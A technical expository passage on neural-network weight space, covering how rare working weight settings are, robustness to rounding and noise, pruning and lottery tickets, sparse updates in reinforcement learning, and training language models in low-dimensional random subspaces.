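Rounding also limits how rare working settings can be. If a model still works with $b$ bits per weight, at least one of the $2^{bN}$ settings on the grid works, so a random pick from the grid has at least one chance in $2^{bN}$ of working. This bound is 2.4 decimal digits per weight at 8 bits and 1.2 at 4 bits, compared with 11.8 in the estimate for Pythia 31M. The comparison is loose, because engineers fit the grid's range to the trained weights, so the bound leaves out how improbable it is for weights to lie far from where they started, and because keeping a good test score is easier than staying within 0.01 nats. Still, it is further evidence that most of those 11.8 digits do not reflect precision that a working model needs.

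### Single weights that matter

A model can tolerate noise in all its weights and still depend heavily on a few of them. *HessFormer* (2025) describes a 2022 finding by Tim Dettmers and colleagues about the lists of numbers that a language model passes between layers. In models with more than 6 billion weights, a few positions in these lists hold values up to 20 times larger than usual, and much of the model's predictive power depends on them. Dettmers and colleagues kept those positions at 16 bits and rounded everything else to 8 bits.

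Mengxia Yu and colleagues found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that setting one particular weight to zero can destroy a language model's ability to produce text and reduce its test scores to the level of guessing.

A model can have a critical weight and still sit in a wide level region. Suppose the critical weight has a value of 1. Adding noise of 0.003 to every weight changes the critical one by about 0.3%, while removing it changes it by 100%. But because the noise affects every weight, it moves a model with 7 billion weights about 250 units through weight space, compared with only 1 unit for removing the critical weight. Most weights are not critical in this way, and the next section covers how many a network can lose.

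### Does longer training make models more fragile?

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added noise to the trained weights in proportion to the spread of the starting weights. The same noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. With enough noise, a model trained for longer ended up worse than one trained for less time, even though it had been better before.

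They explain this with a simple network that multiplies two $d \times d$ matrices of weights and learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but noise of size $\gamma$ then disturbs that feature, which adds about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss. Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and the noise adds back 0.5, so the loss still falls by 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04 while the noise adds 0.1, so the loss rises by 0.06.

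Fine-tuning had a similar effect on a larger model. Springer and colleagues took copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining (general training on a large body of text) and trained each copy to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored over 2% lower on several tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found no such decline in OLMo-7B when it was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

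The real cause may be the learning rate, the size of the training steps, rather than the amount of text. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded the weights of copies saved throughout the training of models with up to 32 billion weights. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage from rounding rose early on, stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the learning rate fell.

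They then trained their own models with 160 million weights on 10 to 100 billion tokens. When they held the learning rate constant and lowered it only at the end, rounding did about the same damage however long the training had lasted. The sum of the curvatures followed the same pattern, staying steady while the learning rate was constant and rising sharply when the learning rate fell. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also finds that lowering the learning rate makes a model's predictions more sensitive to noise.

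Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over each whole run, so their longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used such a gradual schedule, training on more text did increase the damage from rounding. The learning rate therefore explains at least part of the effect, but it may not explain all of it. In their smallest models, with 70 million weights, the damage grew slowly with more text even under the other schedule.

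Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend. In their GPT-2 model, the level region widened throughout training, and they suggest that longer training may make models more robust. They tested only one small model, and the disagreement remains unexplained. Different measurements may explain part of it. Springer and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions worsened under fixed noise, while Chen and colleagues measured the width of a curve.

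If longer training makes a model more fragile, larger models may tolerate more noise partly because they have trained for less time relative to their size. When all the models in a family train on the same text, the larger ones see fewer tokens per weight. Longer training began to harm OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-7B had seen only about 430 per weight at 3 trillion tokens. Separating the effect of size from that of training length would require models of several sizes, each trained for several lengths of time with the same learning-rate schedule.

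A small change to a network's weights can have a much larger effect during training than afterwards. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) altered a model's weights by about one part in 100,000 at a sensitive moment and let training continue. After 200 more steps, the altered model had nearly the same loss as an unaltered one, but the two models' most probable next tokens differed in 35.7% of cases. The change had sent the model towards a different working setting of its weights.

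### Do flat minima generalise better?

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks generalise better at flat minima, where many nearby settings have almost the same loss. Weights in a flat region take fewer digits to specify, so the network has a short description, which the second section linked to good generalisation.

Scherlis and Belrose consider the tendency fairly robust, despite counterexamples, and note that it has inspired training methods that look for flat minima. Chen and colleagues' method adds fresh noise to the weights at every training step. With no noise added after training, their GPT-2 model had a slightly higher loss than one trained without noise, 3.11 instead of 3.05. With noise of 0.03, its loss was much lower, 3.36 instead of 6.08.

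The main objection, from Dinh and colleagues, is that the rescaling described in the first section can make a minimum look sharp without changing what the network computes. In the distance network, the curvature along the output weight $w_5$ is 1/6. If we multiply the weights into that unit by 10 and divide $w_5$ by 10, the function stays the same but the curvature along $w_5$ becomes 100/6. Adding 0.1 to $w_5$ now doubles the unit's contribution instead of increasing it by a tenth. The two settings generalise equally well because they compute the same function, so raw curvature can't explain generalisation by itself.

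Some ways of measuring flatness are less affected by rescaling. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds noise to each layer equal to between 0.9% and 2.5% of the size of that layer's weights. Multiplying a whole layer by 10 therefore also multiplies its noise by 10, but rescaling a single unit can still change the result.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the minimum, such as rescaling. But the coefficient is only the exponent in $V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$. Rescaling can still change the constant in front, so two networks with the same coefficient may have very different volumes.

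Scherlis and Belrose's measure of local volume can differ between two rescaled copies of a network, because one copy may lie much further from the usual starting weights. Training starts from those weights, so the difference gives some indication of which copy training is likely to reach.

Even with these replies, flatness alone doesn't reliably predict how well a network generalises. Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on more images generalised better even though their basins were smaller. Flatness is most informative for comparing networks with the same architecture, similar scales and the same training data.

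## How many of the weights does a working network need?

Some networks keep working when most of their weights are zero. Engineers make networks sparse in this sense by pruning them, which means setting weights to zero and keeping them there. Small image classifiers have matched their original accuracy with under 4% of their weights left, while a language model is usually noticeably worse by the time it has lost half.

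### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. This can remove the wrong weights, because a weight's effect also depends on the inputs it multiplies. Suppose a unit computes $y = 0.5x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.5, which typically changes the output by about 5, whereas removing the 2 would change it by only about 0.2.

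Curvature gives a better score. Near a minimum, moving one weight from $w$ to zero raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 \kappa w^2$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature along that weight. Yann LeCun and colleagues proposed pruning by this estimate in 1990. If the loss is the average squared error, $\kappa$ is twice the average square of the input, so it is 200 for the first weight and 0.02 for the second. Removing the first weight raises the loss by 25, and removing the second raises it by 0.04. Wanda, a popular method for language models, multiplies the size of the weight by the typical size of its input, which gives a similar kind of score with less compute.

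Other methods also adjust the weights that remain. If two inputs are always equal and both have a weight of 1, removing one weight halves the output, but raising the other to 2 restores the original output. SparseGPT, another method for language models, makes corrections like this as it prunes.

### Winning tickets

If a network needs only a few of its weights, it would be cheaper to train just those from the start. Researchers who tried this usually got networks that learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it could work if the remaining weights kept their original starting values. Their procedure was:

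1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each layer (10% in the last layer).
4. Reset the others to their saved starting values, and repeat from step 2.

Frankle and Carbin tried this on a network with 266,000 weights that classified MNIST digits. With 21% of its weights left, the network reached its best validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights, it still learned as fast and as accurately as the full network. When they removed the same weights but drew new starting values for the rest, accuracy fell below the full network's once about 21% of the weights remained. With the original starting values, that didn't happen until 2.9% remained. They called a subnetwork that trains this well from its original starting values a winning ticket. They also conjectured, without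 testing it, that SGD succeeds in large networks by finding and training such a subnetwork.

Frankle and colleagues found winning tickets with the original procedure only in small image classifiers. In larger ones, they had to reset the remaining weights to values from slightly later in training instead of the very start. They called this rewinding. It fits their finding that early training largely determines which linearly connected region a network ends up in.

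The exact starting values also matter less than they first seemed to. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) found that a pruned network could still train well with new starting weights if each new weight had the same sign as the one it replaced.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that winning tickets exist in many kinds of networks but have had little direct practical use. The standard way to find one is to train the full network first, which removes most of the saving.

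### Working networks inside random ones

Pruning can even produce a working network from untrained weights. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues fixed every weight at its random starting value and searched only for a mask, a list of which weights to keep. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score, runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusts the scores with SGD. A weight's score rises when its contribution would push the next unit's input in the direction that lowers the loss. Weights that are switched off also get these updates, so they can come back.

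On CIFAR-10, half the weights of a sufficiently wide random network did as well as the same network fully trained. On ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of the weights of a random Wide ResNet-50. The resulting network was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller standard network, and had fewer weights, but it did not match a trained Wide ResNet-50. The random weights had to come from a suitable distribution. On CIFAR-10, leaving out a factor of $\sqrt2$ from their standard deviation made the results much worse.

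Mathematicians have proved that such subnetworks exist if the random network is large enough. The first proof, by Malach and colleagues, required the random network's size to be polynomial in the size of the target network. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) reduced this to a logarithmic factor. According to the summary of this result in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), a network with $l$ layers of $n$ units can be imitated by pruning a random network that is twice as deep and wider by a factor proportional to $\log(nl)$. The factor also grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

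The logarithm comes from adding up subsets of random numbers. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.5, and we have 20 random numbers between −1 and 1. These numbers have $2^{20}$ subsets, or about a million, and at least one subset usually has a sum within a few millionths of 0.5. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets, so ten times the accuracy takes only three or four more numbers. In the random network, the extra layer provides several routes from each input to each output, and the mask keeps a subset of routes whose combined effect is close to the target weight.

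### Why masks don't make working settings common

A network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ masks. Wide ResNet-50 has about 69 million weights, so about $10^{18\text{ million}}$ masks keep 30% of them. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that even if each subnetwork has only a tiny chance of working, at least one almost certainly will if there are enough of them.

That doesn't help anyone guessing, because nearly all masks fail. Of the million subsets in the example above, only about 440 have a sum within 0.001 of 0.5, so a random subset succeeds about once in 2,400 tries. A single random number between −1 and 1 lands that close to 0.5 once in 1,000 tries, so guessing the mask is slightly harder than guessing the weights. For a target network with a thousand such weights, a random mask would work about once in $10^{3380}$ tries and random weights once in $10^{3000}$.

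So a good mask contains information that would otherwise be in the weights, and an algorithm has to find it. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* notes that pruning a random network to good accuracy is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. In practice, SGD often finds a good mask, just as it often finds good weights. *Double-Scoring* (2026) reports a revised edge-popup that reliably finds working subnetworks with about as much compute as ordinary training.

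### How far language models can be pruned

Researchers usually judge pruned language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares pruning methods on LLaMA-7B, an older model with about 7 billion weights:

| Weights removed | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
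|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.68 |
| 10% | 5.81 | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| 20% | 6.02 | 5.82 | 5.80 |
| 30% | 6.67 | 6.00 | 5.97 |
| 40% | 8.59 | 6.39 | 6.32 |

Removing a well-chosen fifth of the weights has almost no effect on performance. Removing half lowered the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 60.4% to 55.2% with Wanda and to 48.2% with magnitude pruning. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) found that on a model with 13 billion weights, pruning by either kind of simple score broke down rapidly once more than 60% of the weights were gone.

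Models can lose more weights if pruning is gradual and the remaining weights can adapt. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) tested this on OPT-125M, a small model with a perplexity of 27.6. Removing 80% of the weights with SparseGPT raised the perplexity to 2,090, which made the model useless. With the paper's own method, the perplexity was 59 after removing 80% of the weights and 80 after removing 90%. Both results are much worse than the full model's, but they show that how many weights a model can lose depends heavily on the pruning method.

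Removing whole units or other blocks of weights saves more computing time than removing individual weights, but gives less choice about what to cut. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tested such methods at sparsities from 50% to 99% and found that most failed at the highest sparsities, some with infinite perplexity. Its own method also failed on the smaller Qwen3 models at 99%.

Frankle and Carbin retrained their image classifiers after every cut, whereas Wanda and SparseGPT prune a finished language model without retraining it, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Language models may still have fewer spare weights than image classifiers, since they have far more to learn per weight.

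### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this stage and found that only 5–30% of the weights had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14% had changed after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed 85–94%.

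They attributed the difference mainly to the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model mostly learns from text to which it already assigns a high probability, so its weights need little adjustment. When they trained a model to imitate such text, about 90% of its weights stayed the same.

Later work points to rounding as the more immediate cause. Developers usually run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. With a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, Adam moves it by about 0.000003 per step, so this takes some 26 steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero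 gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same.

Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, which is more precise than the bfloat16 copy and lets small changes add up. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that an average training step on a model with 30 billion weights changed 99.5% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6% of the bfloat16 ones. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the most direct test, which repeated the training entirely in 32 bits. The model performed just as well, and the sparsity disappeared.

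Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding makes the changes look sparser but argue that it can't be the whole explanation. They compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either of two models had changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. They conclude that the starting model influences which weights change. Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap, though, because small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily in every run.

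The number of weights that change in training also depends on the optimiser. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced Adam with plain SGD and got similar or better test scores while changing only 0.02–0.46% of the weights. They think SGD changes so few partly because, unlike Adam, it doesn't take larger steps for weights with small gradients.

A network may use all its weights but need only a few of them to change during reinforcement learning. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of a small model's weights and froze the rest. They tried 20 selections that barely overlapped, and nearly all did as well as training every weight. Performance collapsed when they trained less than about 0.01% of the weights.

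Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, found that the choice of weights matters more than this suggests. They trained only the 0.1% of weights to which the model's answers were most sensitive, and got 85% of the improvement that full training gives. Random selections of the same size did much worse. The two studies used different models. Adewuyi and colleagues also raised the learning rate at least a hundredfold for their sparse runs, which may have made up for a poor selection.

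This result describes how far apart two working settings are, and along how many axes of weight space they differ. As Mukherjee and colleagues point out, a dense model is still dense after a sparse change, so the result doesn't mean that a model can do without the weights that stay the same.

### Removable weights and free weights

Weights that make no difference connect the two senses of "sparse". If a weight can take any value, pruning can remove it, and it doesn't make a working setting harder to guess. If each of a network's million weights must be right to three digits, one setting in $10^{3\text{ million}}$ works. If 90% of the weights can instead take any value, the fraction rises to one in $10^{300{,}000}$. In networks that still work after heavy pruning, the fraction of settings that work may therefore be far larger than the number of weights suggests, though still much too small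 for guessing to succeed.

A weight that can be set to zero can't necessarily be set to any other value. Magnitude pruning removes weights that are already close to zero, so it changes the weights less than you might expect from the number removed. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the half closest to zero account for only 7% of the sum of the squared weights. A network that still works without them tolerates a small change to each of them, but it might fail if they took large random values.

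The fourth section's large network with a small teacher inside it has both kinds of weights. Pruning could remove every weight into or out of its spare units, but only the weights into them are free to take any value. The weights out of them must stay at zero.

Weights may also be removable one at a time but not together. Suppose a classifier is right whenever $w_1 + w_2$ is positive, and both weights are 1. The classifier still works if we remove either weight, but removing both makes the sum zero. If we counted both as free, we would conclude that every setting works, but only half do under a distribution centred on zero.

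Retraining weakens the inference further. If the remaining weights have to change after each cut, the removed ones were not free in the original network. We learn only that a sparse working setting exists elsewhere in weight space.

A weight that can't be pruned may still work over a wide range of values. For example, some language models have single critical weights that can't be set to zero but tolerate small amounts of noise.

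## How does training find settings that are so rare?

Training succeeds where guessing fails because rare settings can still be close to where training starts. In a space with many dimensions, the working settings can fill almost none of the volume and still pass close to nearly every starting point. The gradient then gives the direction to move.

### Rare but close by

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example. A list of 1,000 numbers works if the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred add up to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions remove ten dimensions, so the lists that work form a flat sheet with 990 dimensions. The sheet has zero volume because it has no thickness in the other ten. Even if each sum may be off by 0.1, only about one list in $10^{22}$ works when the numbers are drawn from a bell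 curve with standard deviation 1.

Yet a random list is never far from the sheet of lists that work. The sum of a hundred such numbers is typically wrong by about 10, and changing each number by about 0.1 corrects it. A random list is therefore only about 3.7 units from the nearest list that works, while two random lists are about 45 units apart.

The same reasoning applies to any flat sheet with $N-k$ dimensions. Suppose the sheet passes through the centre of the bell curve, which has standard deviation $\sigma$. We can turn the axes so that $k$ of them are at right angles to the sheet. A bell curve with equal spread in every direction looks the same after turning, so the starting point is off by about $\sigma$ along each of those $k$ axes. Its position along the other $N-k$ axes doesn't matter. By Pythagoras,

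$$\text{distance to the sheet} \approx \sigma\sqrt{k}, \qquad \text{typical change per weight} \approx \sigma\sqrt{k/N}.$$

If the sheet misses the centre by a distance $b$, the distance becomes $\sqrt{k\sigma^2 + b^2}$.

With a million weights and 10,000 conditions, the start is 100σ from the sheet, and each weight has to move by about a tenth of σ. If each condition allows a range 1% of σ wide, a random guess has at most about a one in $10^{2.4}$ chance of meeting it, as in the second section, and at most about a one in $10^{24{,}000}$ chance of meeting all 10,000. Four times as many conditions would quadruple the exponent but only double the distance.

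### Wide networks hardly need to move

Each training example puts roughly one condition on the weights, so a network with far more weights than examples can fit every example by changing each weight slightly. Suppose the network's output is a weighted sum of $m$ hidden units that each give about 1, and training has to raise the output by 1. Adding $1/m$ to every output weight is enough. Standard initialisation gives these weights a typical size of $\sqrt{2/m}$. With 100 units, a typical weight of 0.14 changes by 0.01, or 7%. With a million units, the change is 0.07%.

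When the weights move this little, the output is almost a linear function of the changes. The squared error of a linear function is shaped like a bowl, with no false minima where gradient descent could stop. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler described this limit mathematically using what they called the neural tangent kernel.

The limit is only part of the explanation for ordinary networks. Their hidden units learn to respond to new features of the data, which the linear picture leaves out. A language model also usually trains on more tokens than it has weights, so the number of conditions may not be small compared with $N$.

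### What the slope adds to guessing

Testing a random setting shows only whether it works. When working settings are rare, practically every guess fails, and the failures give no clue about where to look next. Training instead uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss along all $N$ weights at once. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient, takes only a few times as long as running the network.

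If the slope of the loss is informative enough, training can find a perfect setting no matter how rare it is. Suppose the loss is $\sum_i (w_i - t_i)^2$, so that only one setting is perfect. The slope along each weight is $2(w_i - t_i)$. Subtracting half its slope from each weight reaches the perfect setting in one step, however many weights there are.

A method that tries small random changes and keeps the improvements would also find these settings, but much more slowly. A random direction in $N$ dimensions has about $1/\sqrt N$ of its length along any particular line. With a million weights, a random step of length 1 typically moves the network only 0.001 towards its target or away from it, and the rest of the step is perpendicular to the target's direction. The number of tries needed grows in proportion to $N$.

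A method that follows the slope might get stuck at a high loss, because real loss landscapes aren't shaped like bowls. Li and colleagues point to two earlier findings that make this less of a worry. Yann Dauphin and colleagues showed in 2014 that the places where the slope vanishes are usually saddle points, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. To trap training, such a place would have to curve upwards in all $N$ directions, which would happen once in $2^N$ cases if each direction were equally likely to curve either way, independently of the others. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues found that the loss often falls steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones, although nobody knows that line before training. Training can still spend a long time on stretches that are nearly flat.

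### Training in a few random directions

If working settings form something like a sheet, a network shouldn't need the freedom to move all its weights independently. Li and colleagues tested this by training networks in random subspaces. They drew starting weights $w_0$ and a random matrix $A$ with $d$ columns, froze both, and set

$$w = w_0 + Az.$$

Training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $z$, which start at zero. Every weight can still change, but only in combinations that $A$ allows. Li and colleagues increased $d$ until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one, and called that value of $d$ the task's intrinsic dimension.

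A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions to learn MNIST digits. Other tasks needed very different numbers:

| Task | Type of network | Weights | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, pixels rearranged | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Playing Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
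| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |

Rearranging the pixels in the same way in every image didn't change how many directions the fully connected network needed, since it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring pixels, needed almost five times as many directions as before. For random labels, the target was 90% accuracy on the training images. Memorising 50,000 labels took 3.8 directions per label, and smaller sets took more per label.

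Li and colleagues also trained 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths on MNIST. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the number of directions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33. So on this task, nearly every extra weight added a dimension to the set of solutions. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why large networks are easier to train.

If learning MNIST amounts to meeting 750 conditions, each allowing a range 1% of σ wide, roughly one setting in $10^{1800}$ works. If all 199,210 weights had to meet such a condition, the fraction would be one in $10^{478{,}000}$. This estimate treats the working region as a flat sheet, and Li and colleagues warn that their experiments measure only the region's dimension, not its volume.

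*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which networks trained to solve a physics equation reached the same final loss as full training, though more slowly, when their weights could move in only 10 random directions.

### Why success comes suddenly

*How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* (Larsen, Fort and colleagues, 2021) repeated the training many times with different random subspaces, using three image classifiers with about 20,000 to 270,000 weights. Nearly every run failed to reach a given target loss when $d$ was below some threshold and nearly every run reached it when $d$ was above, with a higher threshold for lower target losses.

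In three-dimensional space, two random lines almost certainly miss each other, but a random line almost certainly meets an endless flat surface. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in $N$ dimensions, the probability that a random $d$-dimensional subspace meets a flat sheet with $N-k$ dimensions is zero if $d < k$ and one if $d \ge k$.

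Working regions can have any shape, so Larsen and colleagues use a theorem that Yehoram Gordon published in 1988. Imagine standing at the starting weights and marking, on a sphere of radius 1 around you, every direction in which a good enough setting lies. Call the set of marks $S$. Its Gaussian width is

$$G = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\max_{x,\,y \in S}\; g\cdot(x-y),$$

where $g$ is a list of $N$ independent draws from a standard bell curve. $G$ measures how far the marks spread in a random direction, and $G^2$ acts as a dimension. If the marks cover a whole sphere within an $s$-dimensional flat space, $G^2$ is about $s$. Training in $d$ random directions can be expected to succeed when

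$$d + G^2 > N,$$

and to fail when the sum is smaller than $N$. In words, the subspace and the view of the good settings must together have more dimensions than the weight space. If a few hundred directions are enough, good settings must be visible in an enormous range of directions from the start.

Gordon's theorem proves the rule's predictions of failure for a marked set of any shape. The predictions of success are guaranteed only if the set has no dents or gaps, because a subspace might otherwise pass through one and miss the set. Even when the subspace contains a good setting, training still has to find it.

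Larsen and colleagues then trained all the weights normally for 4, 8 or 16 steps before restricting training to random directions. These networks needed fewer directions to reach high accuracy than networks that started from random weights, and more initial steps reduced the number further. The initial steps bring the network closer to good settings, which then fill more of the view, just as the moon would fill more of the sky if we were closer to it.

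If the loss is a bowl whose minimum lies a distance $R$ away, and the good region extends a distance $r_i$ from the minimum along its $i$-th axis, the number of directions needed is at most about

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}.$$

An axis along which the region extends a tenth of $R$ adds 0.99 to the sum, almost a full condition, while an axis along which it extends ten times $R$ adds 0.01. Moving closer lowers every term because it makes $R$ smaller. If the region were an endless flat sheet with no thickness, the distance would make no difference, so the benefit of a few initial steps is evidence that real working regions have a different shape.

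Araya and colleagues show how much shape can matter. A plane and the surface of a ball both have two dimensions, but in three-dimensional space a random line always meets an endless plane, while a random line or even a random plane can easily miss a ball.

Their results also apply to the fourth section's example, in which a student network with 1,000 hidden units must reproduce a teacher with 5. If each unit has an added constant, the student has 102,000 weights, and an exact copy takes between 1,490 and 1,505 random directions. The upper figure comes from the same construction as before, which turns off the spare units. Each spare unit adds one condition. Extra width hardly mattered in Li and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because they required only 90% of normal performance instead of an exact copy.

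Training needs far fewer directions if they are chosen well. Larsen and colleagues trained a network normally and found the main directions in which its weights had moved. When they retrained it from the start along only those directions, 20 to 60 were enough for full accuracy. But a good set of directions, like a good pruning mask, contains information from earlier training.

### Fine-tuning with thirteen numbers

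Pretraining also moves a model closer to good settings for later tasks. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied Li and colleagues' method to pretrained models. Training only 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large, a text model with hundreds of millions of weights, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing with 90% of the accuracy it gets from normal fine-tuning. For pairs of questions, it took 774. The number fell as pretraining continued and was generally lower in larger models. The 90% target is easier than it sounds when there are only two possible answers, because a model that scores 85% after normal fine-tuning needs only 76.5%, and random guessing gives 50%.

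Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with reinforcement learning. They froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights and gave each weight matrix $W$ a small correction:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two directions in which $W$ stretches its input most, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random two-by-two matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which several matrices can share. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91% with 13 such numbers for the whole model, and to 95% with 120. When the model learned to imitate written solutions, it scored 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces a model to store details of the text that are irrelevant to getting the answer right,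 whereas a reward depends only on the answer.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from these figures. Another table in the same paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, lists GSM8K scores of 88.2% for the untrained model and 91.8% for the one with 13 trained numbers. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights, which raised it to 55.2%.

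Morris and colleagues think the model may already have the knowledge it needs, so that training only has to change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested the method on ten models, and some of their results support the first explanation. They trained four numbers in Qwen2.5-7B on a set of harder maths problems. When the model chose its tokens at random according to their probabilities, its score rose from 43.5% to 51.0%. When it always chose the most probable token, it scored 64.0% before training and 63.9% afterwards. Training seems to have made the model give answers it already favoured more often, without enabling it to solve new problems. With four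 or fewer trained numbers, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size gained at most 1.9 points.

The method also works outside maths. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) first trained a larger set of added weights by reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny correction to imitate the result. The correction kept 84–97% of the larger set's performance in maths, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. In maths, this worked better than training the tiny correction directly by reinforcement learning. A subspace can therefore contain a good setting that reinforcement learning confined to it doesn't reach.

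Kulkarni and colleagues also tested how much the gradient helps by replacing it with Bayesian optimisation. This method tries a setting, updates a statistical model of how the score depends on the trained numbers, and uses that model to choose the next setting. With one to four trained numbers, it matched or beat gradient-based training using about 30% of the computing. With 256, it scored 4.7 points lower on the harder maths problems. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search in 64 random directions around pretrained models. The next section explains why even purely random search can succeed there.

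Training 13 numbers is enough only because the model's 7.6 billion weights already hold the results of pretraining. The low dimension shows how little has to change between the pretrained model and a better one. It doesn't measure how hard the pretrained model was to find, and none of these experiments trained a language model from scratch in a random subspace. It also doesn't mean that the model uses only 13 weights, since each trained number changes a large part of the network.

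### When training fails

Training works so reliably partly because engineers have abandoned designs and starting weights that failed. The distance network in the first section often fails. From one start in sixteen, both its hidden units stay off for every input, so the slope is zero along all six weights and SGD never changes them. In a layer with 1,000 such units, the chance that all of them start off is one in $10^{602}$, so spare units also protect against an unlucky start.

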